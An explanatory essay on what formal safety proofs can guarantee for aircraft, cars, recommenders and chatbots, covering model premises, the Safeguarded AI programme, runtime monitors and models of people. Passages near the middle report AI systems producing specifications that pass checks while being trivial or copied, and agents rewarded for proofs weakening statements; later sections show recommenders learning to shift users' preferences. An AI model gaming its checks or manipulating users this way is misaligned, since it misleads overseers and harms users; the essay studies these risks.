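Splitting or simplifying a system requires a model of it. Most closed-loop proofs assume the model and several facts about the real system, which together make five premises.

| Premise | What the proof uses it for |
|---|---|
| The equations are right to within a known error | Computing the next state |
| The state is small, and instruments can measure it | Keeping the calculation feasible and choosing actions |
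| Failure is a region of the state | Defining the margin ℓ |
| Disturbances stay within defensible bounds | Taking the worst case at each step |
| The system in use stays the one in the proof | Relying on the result later |

An aircraft meets all five conditions reasonably well. Two other systems meet them much less well: a recommender system, which picks a person's next video and learns from what the person watches, and a chatbot whose developer updates its network every month. Both are feedback systems because their output changes a person, who then supplies the next input.

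Researchers recognised most of these difficulties years ago. In *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2022, first circulated in 2016), Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry describe human behaviour as hard to model and list five challenges: modelling the environment, writing the specification, modelling components that learn, making the computation scale, and designing systems that are correct from the start. Most verification tools address the challenge of making the computation scale.

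### Equations with a known error

An aircraft's velocity is by definition the rate at which its position changes. It is less certain how the forces on the aircraft depend on speed, attitude and control surfaces, but engineers can measure this in wind tunnels and test flights. They then include the remaining error in the proof as another disturbance.

The braking car shows how a few tests can give a bound for every state. Suppose an engineer tests the brakes at every even speed and the measured deceleration never differs from 5 m/s² by more than 0.2, and that, for physical reasons, this difference can change by at most 0.05 for each m/s of speed. Every speed is within 1 m/s of a tested one, so the difference is at most 0.25 everywhere. The engineer can then assume a deceleration of 4.75 m/s² in the proof, which raises the stopping distance at 20 m/s from 40 metres to 42.1. Without the limit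 on how much the difference changes with speed, tests at 18 and 20 m/s would give no bound for 19.

A recommender's developers have plenty of data but no such limit. Two people with almost identical viewing histories can react to the same video in opposite ways, so observing one person's reaction doesn't bound a model's error in predicting the other's. The data also record reactions to earlier versions of the recommender, and may be a poor guide to how people would react to a version that shows them something else. A model can still predict clicks well on average, but a worst-case proof needs an error bound that holds for each person at each step.

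Even a bound on a model's error may not be enough, because errors accumulate around the loop. Suppose a model predicts a person's interest in a topic on a scale from 0 to 1, with a new error of up to 0.05 each day. If it predicts 0.5 for ten days ahead, the true value could be anywhere on the scale. Unlike an autopilot, which shrinks deviations because engineers built it to hold a course, a recommender has no set state to return to.

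In a feedback loop between a chatbot and its user, the developer has the weights, which describe the chatbot exactly. But the available models of people are much less accurate than the equations of motion for physical systems.

For any of these systems, a proof establishes a conditional: if the real behaviour stays within the model, no failure occurs. For a run that starts in a state the proof covers, it follows that

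P(failure) ≤ P(the real system leaves the model)

The mathematics establishes the inequality, but only evidence about the world can show that its right-hand side is small. That side may be tiny on a dry test track, but if the model excludes ice, then on a winter road it is at least the chance of braking on ice. If nobody can estimate this value, the proof provides no figure for the risk of failure.

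### A state that instruments can measure

Twelve variables describe the motion of a rigid aircraft, and its instruments can measure or estimate all of them. The measurements contain errors, which the standard Hamilton-Jacobi theory does not allow for. Lin and colleagues solve this by fixing the controller in advance. If e is the error in the state estimate, the controller's action is u(x + e), and the closed loop becomes

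dx/dt = f(x, u(x + e), w)

The calculation no longer selects the actions, so it cannot base them on the true state. The error e is then a disturbance like w, and the calculation takes the worst case over both.

The method was tested on an aircraft taxiing along a runway at 5 m/s. A neural network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's distance p from the centre line in metres and its heading error θ in radians. The controller turns the aircraft at the rate tan(−0.013·p − 0.44·θ), and the system fails if the aircraft is 10 metres or more from the centre line.

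If the network always estimates the aircraft's position 3 metres too far to the right, the controller steers until the estimate is zero, so the aircraft settles 3 metres to the left. A constant heading error of 0.1 radians, about 6 degrees, can add another 0.44·0.1/0.013 ≈ 3.4 metres. The calculation also covers errors that vary in any way within their bounds.

Lin and colleagues took the bounds from the network's errors on simulated runway images. With bounds that cover 99.68% of those errors, they proved that the aircraft stays on the runway for 20 seconds. With bounds that cover 99.7%, the same controller is unsafe, although some other choices of its two constants still pass. Each calculation took at most two seconds on a grid of about a million points, so the difficult part is justifying the bounds. If the controller received one image per second and each image had an independent 0.32%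 chance of an error outside the bounds, the proof would not cover about 6% of runs.

The method can also determine when a system needs a better measurement. In a second test, a rover drives in the dark, and its possible position error grows by 0.1 metres per second in each direction. Turning on the headlights resets the error to zero but uses a lot of energy. Lin and colleagues computed how long the rover can safely drive without lights from each state, and used the result to switch the lights on only when necessary. Random testing missed many unsafe states, even with 10,000 simulated runs from each grid state.

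For a recommender, the error in estimating a person's state has no useful bound. A log contains clicks and viewing times, but not mood, beliefs or events at work, all of which affect what the person does next. One user may watch dieting videos out of curiosity and another because of an eating disorder, and their logs may be identical. A sound method has to treat both states as possible, so the recommender could only show videos that are safe for both users. Adding more of the viewing history to the state may not distinguish the two users, and the state grows with every video.

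A chatbot has a complete record of the conversation, which together with the weights determines the probabilities of its next reply. That part of the system's state is measurable but very large. Here too, the person's state is missing from the record, and it affects what happens after the conversation ends.

### Failure as a region

Two aircraft are too close when the distance between them is below a stated limit, and instruments can measure that distance. There is no such threshold for when a user is worse off. A developer can choose a substitute that the tools can work with, such as more than four hours of viewing a day, but a person who watches for three hours and stops sleeping would then count as safe.

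Some harms depend on a comparison between two courses of events. For example, a recommender harms a person who ends up worse off than they would have been without it. In principle, the state can include both courses of events, and the failure set then contains the pairs in which the person is worse off with the recommender. But this doubles the number of variables, and nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a British research programme, nevertheless includes comparisons with doing nothing among the requirements its formal language should express.

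The premise holds for some of a chatbot's actions. If the chatbot can use other software, a program can recognise when it makes a payment above a limit or deletes a protected file. Harm through words is harder to define, because the same paragraph about medication doses can help a nurse and endanger someone else. A trained classifier can define the failure set, but the guarantee then covers only what the classifier marks as harmful.

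### Disturbances with limits

Aviation authorities use long flight experience to specify the gusts that an aircraft must withstand. Physics can limit even the effect that people have on a system. For example, a cruise controller doesn't need to predict what the driver in front intends to do, because a car on ordinary tyres cannot brake at much more than 10 m/s².

For a chatbot, the user's next message is a disturbance. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces, there are 10^500 possible messages of 100 pieces. Using the set of all possible messages as the bound is hard to dispute, but it is useless if the person in the mathematical model can also react in any way. Every reply could then lead to harm, so the maximal safe set would be empty. A proof needs a narrower assumption about what people do, and a justification for that assumption.

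A recommender also faces people who study its ranking to exploit it, whereas a physical disturbance such as wind does not adapt to exploit a controller's weaknesses. Past data cannot bound what these people will do, because they look for actions that the developers did not expect.

### A system that keeps changing

An aircraft changes slowly through wear, which mechanics can inspect, and its manufacturer needs approval for design changes. Software updates are more frequent, but a proof's conclusion can still hold after a small update if the proof has some slack. Take the system x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t) + w(t), with w between −1 and 1. If x(t) is in the interval from −2.5 to 2.5, then x(t+1) is at most 1.25 + 1 = 2.25 in magnitude. The interval therefore remains invariant after any update that changes the next state by at most 0.25. For a neural controller, a verifier can try to bound the difference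 between the old and new networks, which may take less work than repeating the whole proof.

A safety filter allows larger changes because its proof does not depend on the driving policy. Engineers can replace the driving network every day, as long as the fallback, the monitor and the physics stay the same.

A recommender that learns from its users updates its weights during normal operation. These weights depend on what people watch and affect future recommendations, so they are part of the system's state and may add millions of variables to it. One could hold the weights constant during the period the proof covers, but the guarantee would then end at the next training run.

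A proof about the chatbot's September network does not cover October's. The update is supposed to change the chatbot's replies, so a bound on the difference between the two networks is unlikely to be small. Repeating the proof also takes time. The grayscale camera problem alone took Akinwande and colleagues the equivalent of 43 days on one processor, which is longer than the gap between monthly updates. Users also change from month to month, for example by relying on the chatbot for more important decisions, so the model of users in the proof can become outdated even if the developer doesn't change the weights.

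### The argument over guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed that developers seek guarantees for powerful AI systems in general, with each guarantee based on a world model, a specification and a verifier. Critics doubt that anyone can build the world model. They point out that even self-driving cars, after years of heavy investment, have no proof that they will not crash. Such a proof could cover only a simplified version of the road.

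The critics consider biological and social processes much harder still. Predicting whether a new DNA sequence will harm people could require a simulation of the human body. The starting state would also be hard to measure. In 2024, researchers mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and the data took up 1.4 petabytes. To predict whether a chatbot's answer will spread misinformation, a model would have to include the people who may repeat it and the contexts in which they do so, because even a true statement can mislead out of context.

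Another objection is that someone who uses a chatbot over the internet cannot easily tell whether the proof applies to the network that produces the answers. For a physical machine, an inspector would have to check that its parts match the design in the proof.

Defenders answer that the useful claims are narrower. A DNA synthesis machine could compare each order with a list of known pathogens, without predicting what the sequence does in a body. Engineers can also design new systems with a proof in mind instead of having to verify arbitrary ones. An untrusted AI system could then supply a design and its proof, and a small trusted program would check the proof.

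The narrower claims can be proved because they satisfy the five premises. For example, a list of forbidden sequences is a precise failure set, and checking a sequence against it requires no model of biology. But the proof covers less than people wanted, since a new pathogen is not on the list. The gap is especially large when the possible harm lies outside the modelled system. We can prove that a program never drives a motor in two directions at once, but proving that its messages never trigger an undiscovered flaw in someone else's server would require a model of that server.

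The critics therefore have a strong case against near-term guarantees about people's bodies and minds, but a much weaker one against a proof about a login check or a screening list, provided that people who use the proof do not mistake it for a broader guarantee.

### Checking the assumptions during operation

As an additional layer of protection, Ammann proposes monitoring observations at runtime for signs that the mathematical model of the surroundings is wrong. The monitor predicts the set of possible next states, enlarges it to allow for sensor error, and raises an alarm if the reading falls outside that set. A backup controller can then take over.

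If a car starts to brake at 20 m/s and the model allows braking between 4 and 5 m/s², its speed after 0.2 seconds should be between 19.0 and 19.2 m/s. If the speed sensor can be off by up to 0.1 m/s, any reading above 19.3 m/s contradicts the model. On ice that reduces braking to 2.5 m/s², the true speed is 19.5 m/s and the reading is at least 19.4 m/s, so the monitor detects the problem within 0.2 seconds.

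That is too late if the car started braking 50 metres from stopped traffic, which is the stopping distance in the model. On the ice the car needs 80 metres, so it hits the traffic at about 12 m/s. To prevent this, the system has to detect the ice before it depends on the brakes, for instance by testing them lightly further away, and then slow down early enough.

The absence of an alarm is also only limited evidence that the model is accurate. It means the observations so far fit the model, but if a car has only braked gently, those observations don't test the part of the model that matters in an emergency.

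For a chatbot, a model that allows every possible message would never trigger an alarm, because no message can contradict it, while a model with narrow predictions could trigger many, since people often do unexpected things. The harm may also occur where the monitor has no data. It also isn't obvious what the backup should do. Ending the conversation is easy to implement, but it may be wrong for a user in distress.

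### What the British programme now funds

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched a programme called Safeguarded AI to develop the proposal, with Dalrymple as its first director. According to Ammann, who now directs it, the programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could operate in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, in order to build agreement that powerful AI should only act through verified "gatekeepers".

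ARIA has since cancelled a planned arm of the programme that would have developed specialised AI for the work, a decision described in its interview with Dalrymple, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Dalrymple expected general models to acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the arm's £18 million to tools for modelling and proof. It later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application.

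As of December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists a total budget of £59 million, including £22 million for eight projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for production software and hardware. Earlier projects on physical systems will run to their scheduled end, and one team is modelling pharmaceutical supply chains. Dalrymple is now a technical adviser. The programme ends in late 2027, and Ammann still hopes to extend the methods to energy, transport and medical devices.

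ARIA attributes the change to the rapid progress of AI and the urgent need for better cybersecurity, and Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The change does not show that modelling physical systems had failed, but it did move funding to the field where the five premises hold best.

### When the program is almost its own model

A compiled program is a list of instructions, and the processor's specification defines what each instruction does to memory. Together these give a nearly complete model of how the program runs, so nobody has to estimate equations from data. The state is the content of memory and registers, which is large but exact. Failure can be defined as a crash or an access to forbidden memory. The disturbance is the input, and the program can limit its size by rejecting any input that is too long. The program stays the same until someone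 replaces the file, and a user can check that the file matches the verified one.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs of security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's model Claude wrote the proofs in a collaboration with the company Theorem. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs and show that each one exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, for every input under 64 MB. The kernel of the proof assistant Rocq, a small program that checks each logical step, accepted the proofs. The work took a few weeks.

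The proofs cover every possible input, even though the number of inputs has more than 150 million digits. This is possible because programs often treat many inputs the same way. If a loop checks before each read that the next byte exists, one proof by induction shows that its reads are safe for files of any length. Keles (2026) notes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that Claude wrote a billion lines of Rocq for the project. Rocq's kernel can check these lines, which are too many for any person to review.

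The requirements came from existing tests, in which programmers had already defined what counts as a failure. Proving that a library never crashes doesn't show that it has no other bugs. An image decoder could return the wrong picture for every file and still be proven crash-free.

Even here, the model doesn't exactly match the real machine. The proofs assume a single-threaded program, a fixed amount of memory, and a model of Linux on a RISC-V processor. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes similar work for x86, which is far more common but harder to model. A proof about the compiled program doesn't depend on a correct compiler. An Ethereum Foundation review of another proof project lists the assumptions behind that project's proofs, including the correctness of the proof checker and of a translation of the official RISC-V specification.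 These assumptions are much easier to examine than a model of a person.

Someone could prove that the software running a chatbot never crashes or reads forbidden memory. That would protect the computer from some attacks, but the proof would not cover how the chatbot's replies affect a user.

### Why cheaper proofs do not supply the model

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing proofs is an ideal task for language models because the checker rejects every invalid attempt. No equivalent checker can confirm that the model of the system matches the real system or that the requirement matches what people want, because neither the real system nor what people want is part of the formal proof.

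*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives examples of how this goes wrong even for software. In one benchmark, researchers asked Claude for a formal specification of how Etcd, a data store, keeps its copies consistent. Claude essentially reproduced a specification from the appendix of the paper that introduced the general method. It passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Such specifications from leading AI models scored almost 100% for syntax but about 46% for agreement with the actual code.

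A requirement can also become trivial. In another of their examples, an AI system had to formalise the false claim that 3^x = 5 implies 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). It declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so any conclusion follows from that assumption, and the false claim has a valid but worthless proof. A world model can have a similar flaw. If it assumes that users never believe a false statement, then "no false statement misleads a user" has a short, valid proof.

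Tolmach and Klaus add that an AI agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement instead of finding the bug. Ammann expects that as proofs become more extensive, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to understand and audit. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* similarly reports that, in cryptography, writing the "trusted base" was harder than writing the proofs, although the work exposed an error in 30 pages of mathematics.

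Engineers can test a model of a program by running both on the same inputs and comparing the results. They can test a model of an aircraft by comparing it with test flights. A person cannot have the same conversation twice from the same state, because the first conversation changes the person. AI may well help researchers design experiments and propose better models of people, but the experiments still take time, and some would be unethical because they risk causing the harm under study.

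Proofs that take less effort help with frequent updates. If the model and the requirement stay valid, an AI system can attempt a new proof for each version of a controller. A failed attempt can also reveal a missing assumption while the design is still easy to change.

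## How a proof can represent a person

An airliner's collision avoidance system can tell the pilot to climb, but the pilot flies the aircraft, so a proof that two aircraft stay apart needs a model of the pilot. VerticalCAS, one of the problems in the contest of Sasaki and colleagues, uses a simple model. Every second, one of nine small neural networks issues an advisory such as "do not descend", and the pilot may respond with any acceleration the benchmark lists for that advisory. For "do not descend" there are three (8.05, 9.39 or 10.73 feet per second squared upwards), which apply until the aircraft stops descending. The aircraft starts out descending towards an intruder in level flight 129 to 133 feet below. A proof must show that the vertical distance exceeds 100 feet at each of the next ten seconds, whichever accelerations the pilot chooses.

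Every tool in the contest used a fixed rule for the pilot instead of checking all the choices. The rule was either "middle", which always picks the middle acceleration, or "worst", which always picks the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder.

| Initial climb rate (feet per second) | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| −19.5 | verified | verified |
| −22.5 | verified | falsified |
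| −25.5 | falsified | falsified |
| −28.5 | falsified | falsified |

CORA and CROWN-Reach agree on all eight verdicts, and JuliaReach, which ran only the middle rule, agrees on those four.

At an initial vertical speed of −22.5 feet per second, the verdict depends entirely on the model of the pilot. If the networks advise against descending from the first second, a pilot who starts 129 feet above the intruder and pulls up at 9.39 feet per second squared comes within 102.8 feet after two seconds and then moves away. A pilot who pulls up at 8.05, only 14% less, is 100.1 feet above the intruder after two seconds and 97.7 after three.

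With three choices per second, a pilot could respond in up to 3^10 = 59,049 ways over ten seconds, and each rule covers one of them. A violation under the worst rule also refutes the original requirement, because the benchmark allows that sequence. A proof under either rule shows only that the sequence it covers is safe. Even the worst rule picks the worst acceleration one second at a time, which may not produce the worst sequence. A pilot who pulls up hard at first might get the all-clear sooner, and after an all-clear the benchmark allows the pilot to accelerate downwards again. So the proof for −19.5 doesn't show that every sequence is safe. To show that, a tool would have to track the states that result from all the allowed accelerations at every step.

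The full requirement still assumes that pilots obey at once. If the pilot does nothing for the first second while descending at 22.5 feet per second, the aircraft is then 106.5 feet above the intruder, and even the strongest allowed pull-up leaves it only 89 feet above a second later.

### What designers assume about people

The operational design domain of a system is the set of conditions and behavioural assumptions under which its designers expect it to operate safely. For VerticalCAS, it includes the assumptions that the intruder flies level and the pilot obeys advisories. Bajcsy and Fisac call the part about people's choices the predictive action bound. It is the set of actions that a person is assumed to be able to take in a given situation. For VerticalCAS, the bound contains three upward accelerations after a "do not descend" advisory. After an all-clear, it contains a gentle upward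 acceleration, a gentle downward acceleration, and zero acceleration.

Designers can choose how cautiously to bound a person's actions. The most cautious bound contains every physically possible action. A "normative" bound leaves some out, for example by assuming that nobody knowingly does something that will harm them. Designers can also derive a bound in different ways, or do without one, and these choices lead to different guarantees.

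| Model of the person | What a proof can show | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| A bounded disturbance | No failure, whatever the person does within the bound | One action outside the bound |
| A probability distribution over actions | Failure is less likely than a stated limit | People whose actions have other probabilities |
| A player with goals | No failure while the person acts roughly as the goals predict | A goal the model lacks, or a sudden change of mind |
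| Someone whom the system changes | Limits on what happens to the person, too | A wrong rule for how people change |

### The price of a wide bound

Two cars are travelling at 20 m/s, one behind the other, and the rear car brakes at 5 m/s² as soon as the front car brakes. If the proof assumes that the driver in front never brakes harder than 6 m/s², the rear car needs a gap of 6.7 metres. If the assumed limit is 10 m/s², about the most that ordinary tyres allow, the gap has to be 20 metres. A designer who chooses the lower limit gets a car that fits into denser traffic, but if the driver in front then brakes at 10 m/s², the cars collide after 1.6 seconds at a relative speed of about 8 m/s.

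A wider bound allows more behaviour in the worst case, so the maximal safe set can only shrink or stay the same. The loss is moderate for a car that follows another, but when people have to pass close to each other it can make the task impossible. Suppose a car overtakes another with 1.5 metres between them and a wall on its other side. If the bound lets the slower driver swerve at 5 m/s², that driver can close the gap in under 0.8 seconds. The maximal safe set then contains no overtaking position, and a filter that enforced it would never let the faster car pass.

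In *Safety with Agency*, Lidard and colleagues (2025) built a safety filter for simulated car racing. They trained it with opponents that drive normally rather than adversarially, because an adversary could always side-swipe the car, making overtaking impossible. They acknowledge that they cannot guarantee the absence of collisions while still allowing the cars to race.

### Predictions with adjustable confidence

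People who walk across a room usually head for something. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, used this to plan the path of a small drone that shares a room with a walking person. Their program assigns each possible step u from position x the probability

P(u | x) = e^(β·Q(x,u)) / (the sum of e^(β·Q) over all possible steps)

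where Q is minus the distance the person walks in total by taking step u and then going straight to the goal. The number β determines how strongly the prediction favours efficient steps. Suppose the goal is 5 metres ahead and the person can step one metre forward, left, right or back. Then Q is −5 for the forward step, −6.1 for a sideways step and −7 for the backward step.

| β | Forward | Left or right, each | Back |
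|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 26% | 25% | 24% |
| 1 | 56% | 18% | 8% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 0.002% | almost 0 |

Earlier work called β the person's rationality. Fisac and colleagues treat it as confidence in the model, since someone who walks around a puddle that the drone can't see is acting rationally even though the model predicts their path poorly. The program uses Bayes' rule to update its estimate of β after each observed step. If it starts with β = 0.05 and β = 10 equally likely, three forward steps raise the probability of β = 10 to about 98%. One sideways step then cuts it to below 1%, and the predictions spread out in all directions. The actual program uses about ten values of β and gradually discounts old observations.

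The drone's program accepts a path if the predicted probability of a collision is at most 1%. It uses a worst-case bound rather than a probability for the drone's own motion. A Hamilton-Jacobi calculation determines how far the drone can stray from its planned path, and the program counts a collision if the drone would touch the person at any position within that distance of the path.

For the tests, 16 people walked 48 paths in total, and a simulated drone flew among the recordings. In one setting, the walkers had to avoid a coffee spill that the drone's model did not include. The drone kept farther from them and arrived sooner with the adjustable β than with β fixed at 0.05 or 10. When people walked to a goal missing from the model, the distances were similar for all three versions, but the adjustable one was several seconds faster. Because the walks were recordings, nobody could react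 to the drone, which matches the model's assumption that people ignore it.

To save time, the program applies the 1% limit to the highest probability of a collision at any single moment, rather than to the probability over the whole path. If ten moments each carried an independent risk of 1%, the total would be 9.6%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this approximation is optimistic, and rely on constant replanning to correct it. When β, the confidence in the model, is near zero, all the steps in the model become about equally likely. But those steps include only standing still and walking at the current estimated speed, so the model doesn't cover a person who suddenly starts to run, whatever the value of β.

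Someone also has to choose the probability limit. A limit of zero might prevent the drone from ever taking off, because the person has some chance of being almost anywhere in the room a few seconds later.

### A driver who may give way

Drivers do react to each other, and a robot car that assumes otherwise may wait at a roundabout for a long time. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, model the other driver as a player in a game, with goals such as making progress, staying near the speed limit, driving smoothly and not crashing. They estimated the weight of each goal from recorded traffic. The driver is either a "leader", who expects the robot to adapt, or a "follower", who adapts to the robot. The program then turns this model into a predictive action bound:

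1. It estimates from the last two seconds of driving which role the driver has and how well the model fits, again with a confidence number β.
2. It predicts how probable each of a sample of possible manoeuvres is over the next two seconds, and discards those with a probability of 0.001 or less.
3. It takes the strongest and weakest acceleration and turning in the remaining manoeuvres as the bound.
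4. It looks up the backward reachable tube for this bound, which it has computed in advance, and overrides the robot's planner at the edge of the tube.

If the driver's behaviour fits neither role, β falls, fewer manoeuvres are improbable enough to discard, and the bound widens towards everything the car can physically do. The table shows the average number of time steps per run in which the filter overrode the planner, with 20 simulated runs for each entry. The distracted driver holds the controls constant and reacts to nothing.

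| Other driver | Roundabout, full bound | Roundabout, adaptive bound | Motorway, full bound | Motorway, adaptive bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays the game well | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 9.2 |
| Plays it with errors | 29.8 | 7.3 | 43.2 | 17.4 |
| Distracted | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

None of these runs ended in a collision, but 20 runs without a collision only show with 95% confidence that the collision rate is below 14%. Both parts of the model were necessary. Without the confidence estimate, the robot relied on the game even when the other driver was distracted, and 25% of the roundabout runs ended in a collision. With the confidence estimate but a model in which drivers ignore the robot, the filter overrode the planner for 24.7 steps even when the driver was cooperative, no better than with the full bound.

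A bound that can widen also undermines the proof behind safety filters, because the set of states from which the fallback can keep the system safe depends on the bound. Suppose the bound on the front driver's braking is 6 m/s², and the filter lets the car come within 7 metres of the driver in front. If that driver does something odd and the bound widens to 10 m/s², the car needs 20 metres. It is now in an unsafe state, even though every action the filter allowed followed its rule. The distracted driver in the simulations behaved oddly from the start, which gave the program time to detect it. Someone who gives way and then changes their mind would be a harder test.

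Tian and colleagues also replayed 200 recorded encounters between human drivers. The adaptive tube was smaller than the full one, and drivers entered it less often. But drivers sometimes entered even the smallest tube the method could produce, which uses the actions each driver actually took over the next two seconds. People evidently accept positions that a worst-case calculation rules out, even when the calculation uses the true range of the other driver's actions.

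### A driver whom the filter can overrule

In the racing study of Oh and colleagues, a person drives the car and a safety filter can change the driver's commands. The filter's proof holds for any driving policy, including a human's, so it requires no bound on the driver's actions. It requires bounds only on the actions of people the filter can't control, such as the opponent.

A filter that takes over abruptly may be safe but unpleasant. Oh and colleagues therefore compared a last-resort filter, which switches to the fallback at the edge of the safe set, with a "human-centred" one. The latter looks for the action u closest to the driver's own that satisfies

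Q(x, u) ≥ 0.7·V(x)

where V(x) is the safety value of the current state and Q(x, u) is the value if the car takes action u now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. This is a control barrier condition with α = 0.3, so the filter starts to correct the driver early and gently.

The study took place in a realistic racing simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Its operational design domain was narrow, limited to the Silverstone circuit, one type of car, ideal weather at 26 °C, no wind and no tyre wear. Each of the 83 participants drove a ten-minute test session, with five minutes of unassisted driving before and after it. In the test session, 29 people had the human-centred filter, 29 had the last-resort filter and 25 had no filter, though all of them knew they might get AI assistance.

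| Middle session | Human-centred | Last-resort |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the time the filter intervened | 30.3% | 19.7% |
| Average change to the driver's commands | 0.184 | 0.305 |

The human-centred filter intervened more often than the last-resort filter but changed the commands less, as measured by the combined change in steering, throttle and brake, each on a scale from −1 to 1. People who drove with it reported a significantly stronger sense of control than those with the last-resort filter, and were more satisfied than either of the other groups. They had almost no failures, significantly fewer than the drivers without help. The differences in collisions alone were not significant, and neither were the differences in failures between the two filters. Oh and colleagues conclude that their filter does not reduce the driver's sense of control compared with no filter, but this rests on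 finding no significant difference between groups of 29 and 25 people, which does not rule out a small loss.

These results are experimental, not a proof, because V and Q are learned approximations. When the filter searched the whole range of actions for one that satisfied the inequality, its safety record was unsatisfactory. The final version considers only 2,000 mixtures of the driver's action and the fallback's, so it depends less on Q being accurate for unusual actions.

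In the last session, everyone drove without a filter again. Those who had never had one continued to improve their lap times, while the other two groups got slower and ended up slightly behind. The differences were not statistically significant, but Oh and colleagues see a possible sign of over-reliance. If they are right, the filter kept the car on the track but also made the driver slightly less able to do so, an effect that does not appear in the car's state.

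### Systems that change their users

To include such an effect, the model needs variables for the person's own condition and a rule for how the system's actions change them. Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, call this a formal interaction model. The system and each user have an internal state, and the outputs of each are inputs to the other. They illustrate it with a viewer's attention span a, which fades over time and recovers when the recommended video has a high quality q:

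a(t+1) = 0.5·a(t) + q(t), and watch time = q(t)·a(t)

The methods for other feedback systems apply here too. For example, if the quality always stays between 0.5 and 1, the interval from 1 to 2 is invariant, because 0.5·1 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.5·2 + 1 = 2. So if the viewer's attention starts in this interval, it never falls below 1. But the proof assumes that viewers keep 50% of their attention from one video to the next, and nobody has measured that figure. If they keep only 30%, their attention can fall to about 0.71.

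Preferences can be modelled in the same way. Suppose a site has calm videos and heated ones, and a viewer's preference p runs from −1 (only calm) to 1 (only heated). Every video moves the preference a tenth of the way towards its own end of the scale:

p(t+1) = 0.9·p(t) + 0.1·s(t), where s is 1 for a heated video and −1 for a calm one

For a viewer with preference p, a calm video produces engagement of −p. A heated one produces 2p, because it holds the people who like it for twice as long. Take a viewer who starts at p = −0.3. A recommender that maximises engagement with the next video shows a calm one, which yields 0.3, since a heated one would yield −0.6. It keeps showing calm videos, and the viewer's preference drifts towards −1. It could instead show only heated videos, despite the viewer's annoyance, until the preference changes.

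| Videos shown | Total engagement, only calm | Total engagement, only heated |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.4 | 3.1 |
| 16 | 10.3 | 10.8 |
| 50 | 43.0 | 74.1 |

When the recommender plans over 16 or more videos, it gets more engagement by changing the viewer's preferences. No one has to program this as a goal, because it follows from maximising engagement over a long enough horizon. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out this incentive in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* and note that companies increasingly train recommenders for long-term engagement. Making the recommender short-sighted does not solve the problem, since in this example a short-sighted recommender also pushes the viewer to an extreme.

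Carroll and colleagues propose to estimate these effects before a recommender goes into use. They train a network on records of what people saw and chose, so that it predicts how preferences will develop under a new recommender. It has to infer the preferences, because the records contain only choices, and for this it assumes a known rule for how preferences lead to choices. To judge the predicted change, they compare it with "safe shifts", changes that they are willing to trust. One candidate is the way preferences would develop if the recommendations were random, as an approximation to having no recommender. The measure is

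D = the sum over time of (engagement with the chosen items under the actual preferences − engagement with the same items under the safe-shift preferences)

In the example, the preference would drift towards zero if the videos were random. After 50 videos, D is about 80 for the heated plan and 40 for the calm one. The measure therefore flags both plans, the heated one more strongly.

In a simulation with a more elaborate model of preferences, the learned network predicted the shifts almost as well as a calculation that used the true rules. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning drove the users' preferences to a single spot, and a short-sighted one did the same to a lesser degree. By the researchers' measure, the reinforcement learning recommender was 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which was 40% worse than a recommender trained with a penalty on D. The penalised recommender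 still generated engagement.

The experiment involved no real users. The penalty is not a guarantee, because the learned network has no error bound for a new recommender. With a trusted model, one could also use a safety filter. To keep p between −0.5 and 0.5, the filter would block heated videos whenever p is above 0.44 and calm videos whenever p is below −0.44. In the model, this keeps p within the range forever. But if each video really moves people a fifth of the way instead of a tenth, a viewer at 0.44 who sees a heated video ends up at 0.55, outside the range, and the data the filter uses would not show the failure.

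Later work has not closed this gap. Dean and colleagues surveyed models of recommender systems and found that most are used to anticipate or control effects on society, while fewer are used to monitor what happens to users. Most studies also model either viewers or the people who make the videos, even though a recommender influences both and viewers' options depend on what the makers decide to produce.

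### Can a changed preference be a failure?

A designer can mathematically define p > 0.5 as a failure. That threshold is hard to justify because people's preferences change all the time, often in ways they welcome. Carroll and colleagues consider using a person's initial preferences as the standard, but call this "very crude", since it would flag every new interest. The random baseline allows for some change, but someone who discovers opera through a good recommendation also moves away from that baseline. Carroll and colleagues accept such false alarms, and treat a large D as a reason to investigate rather than as proof of harm.

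Two viewers can also develop the same preference in different ways. One may come to like heated political videos after reading widely about politics, and another after watching a hundred misleading clips. A failure set defined only by the final preference includes both viewers or neither. To distinguish them, the state would have to record how each viewer's preference formed.

Bajcsy and Fisac instead define failure as the violation of a critical need, such as the need not to be injured, financially ruined or psychologically harmed, and leave other preferences to the system's ordinary objective. Losing one's savings to a gambling habit that heated videos encouraged would be a failure, but a growing taste for the videos would not. This definition is easier to defend, though it permits changes that many people would object to if they foresaw them.

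Someone still has to say what the needs are. Bajcsy and Fisac distinguish four sources.

| | Stated openly | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
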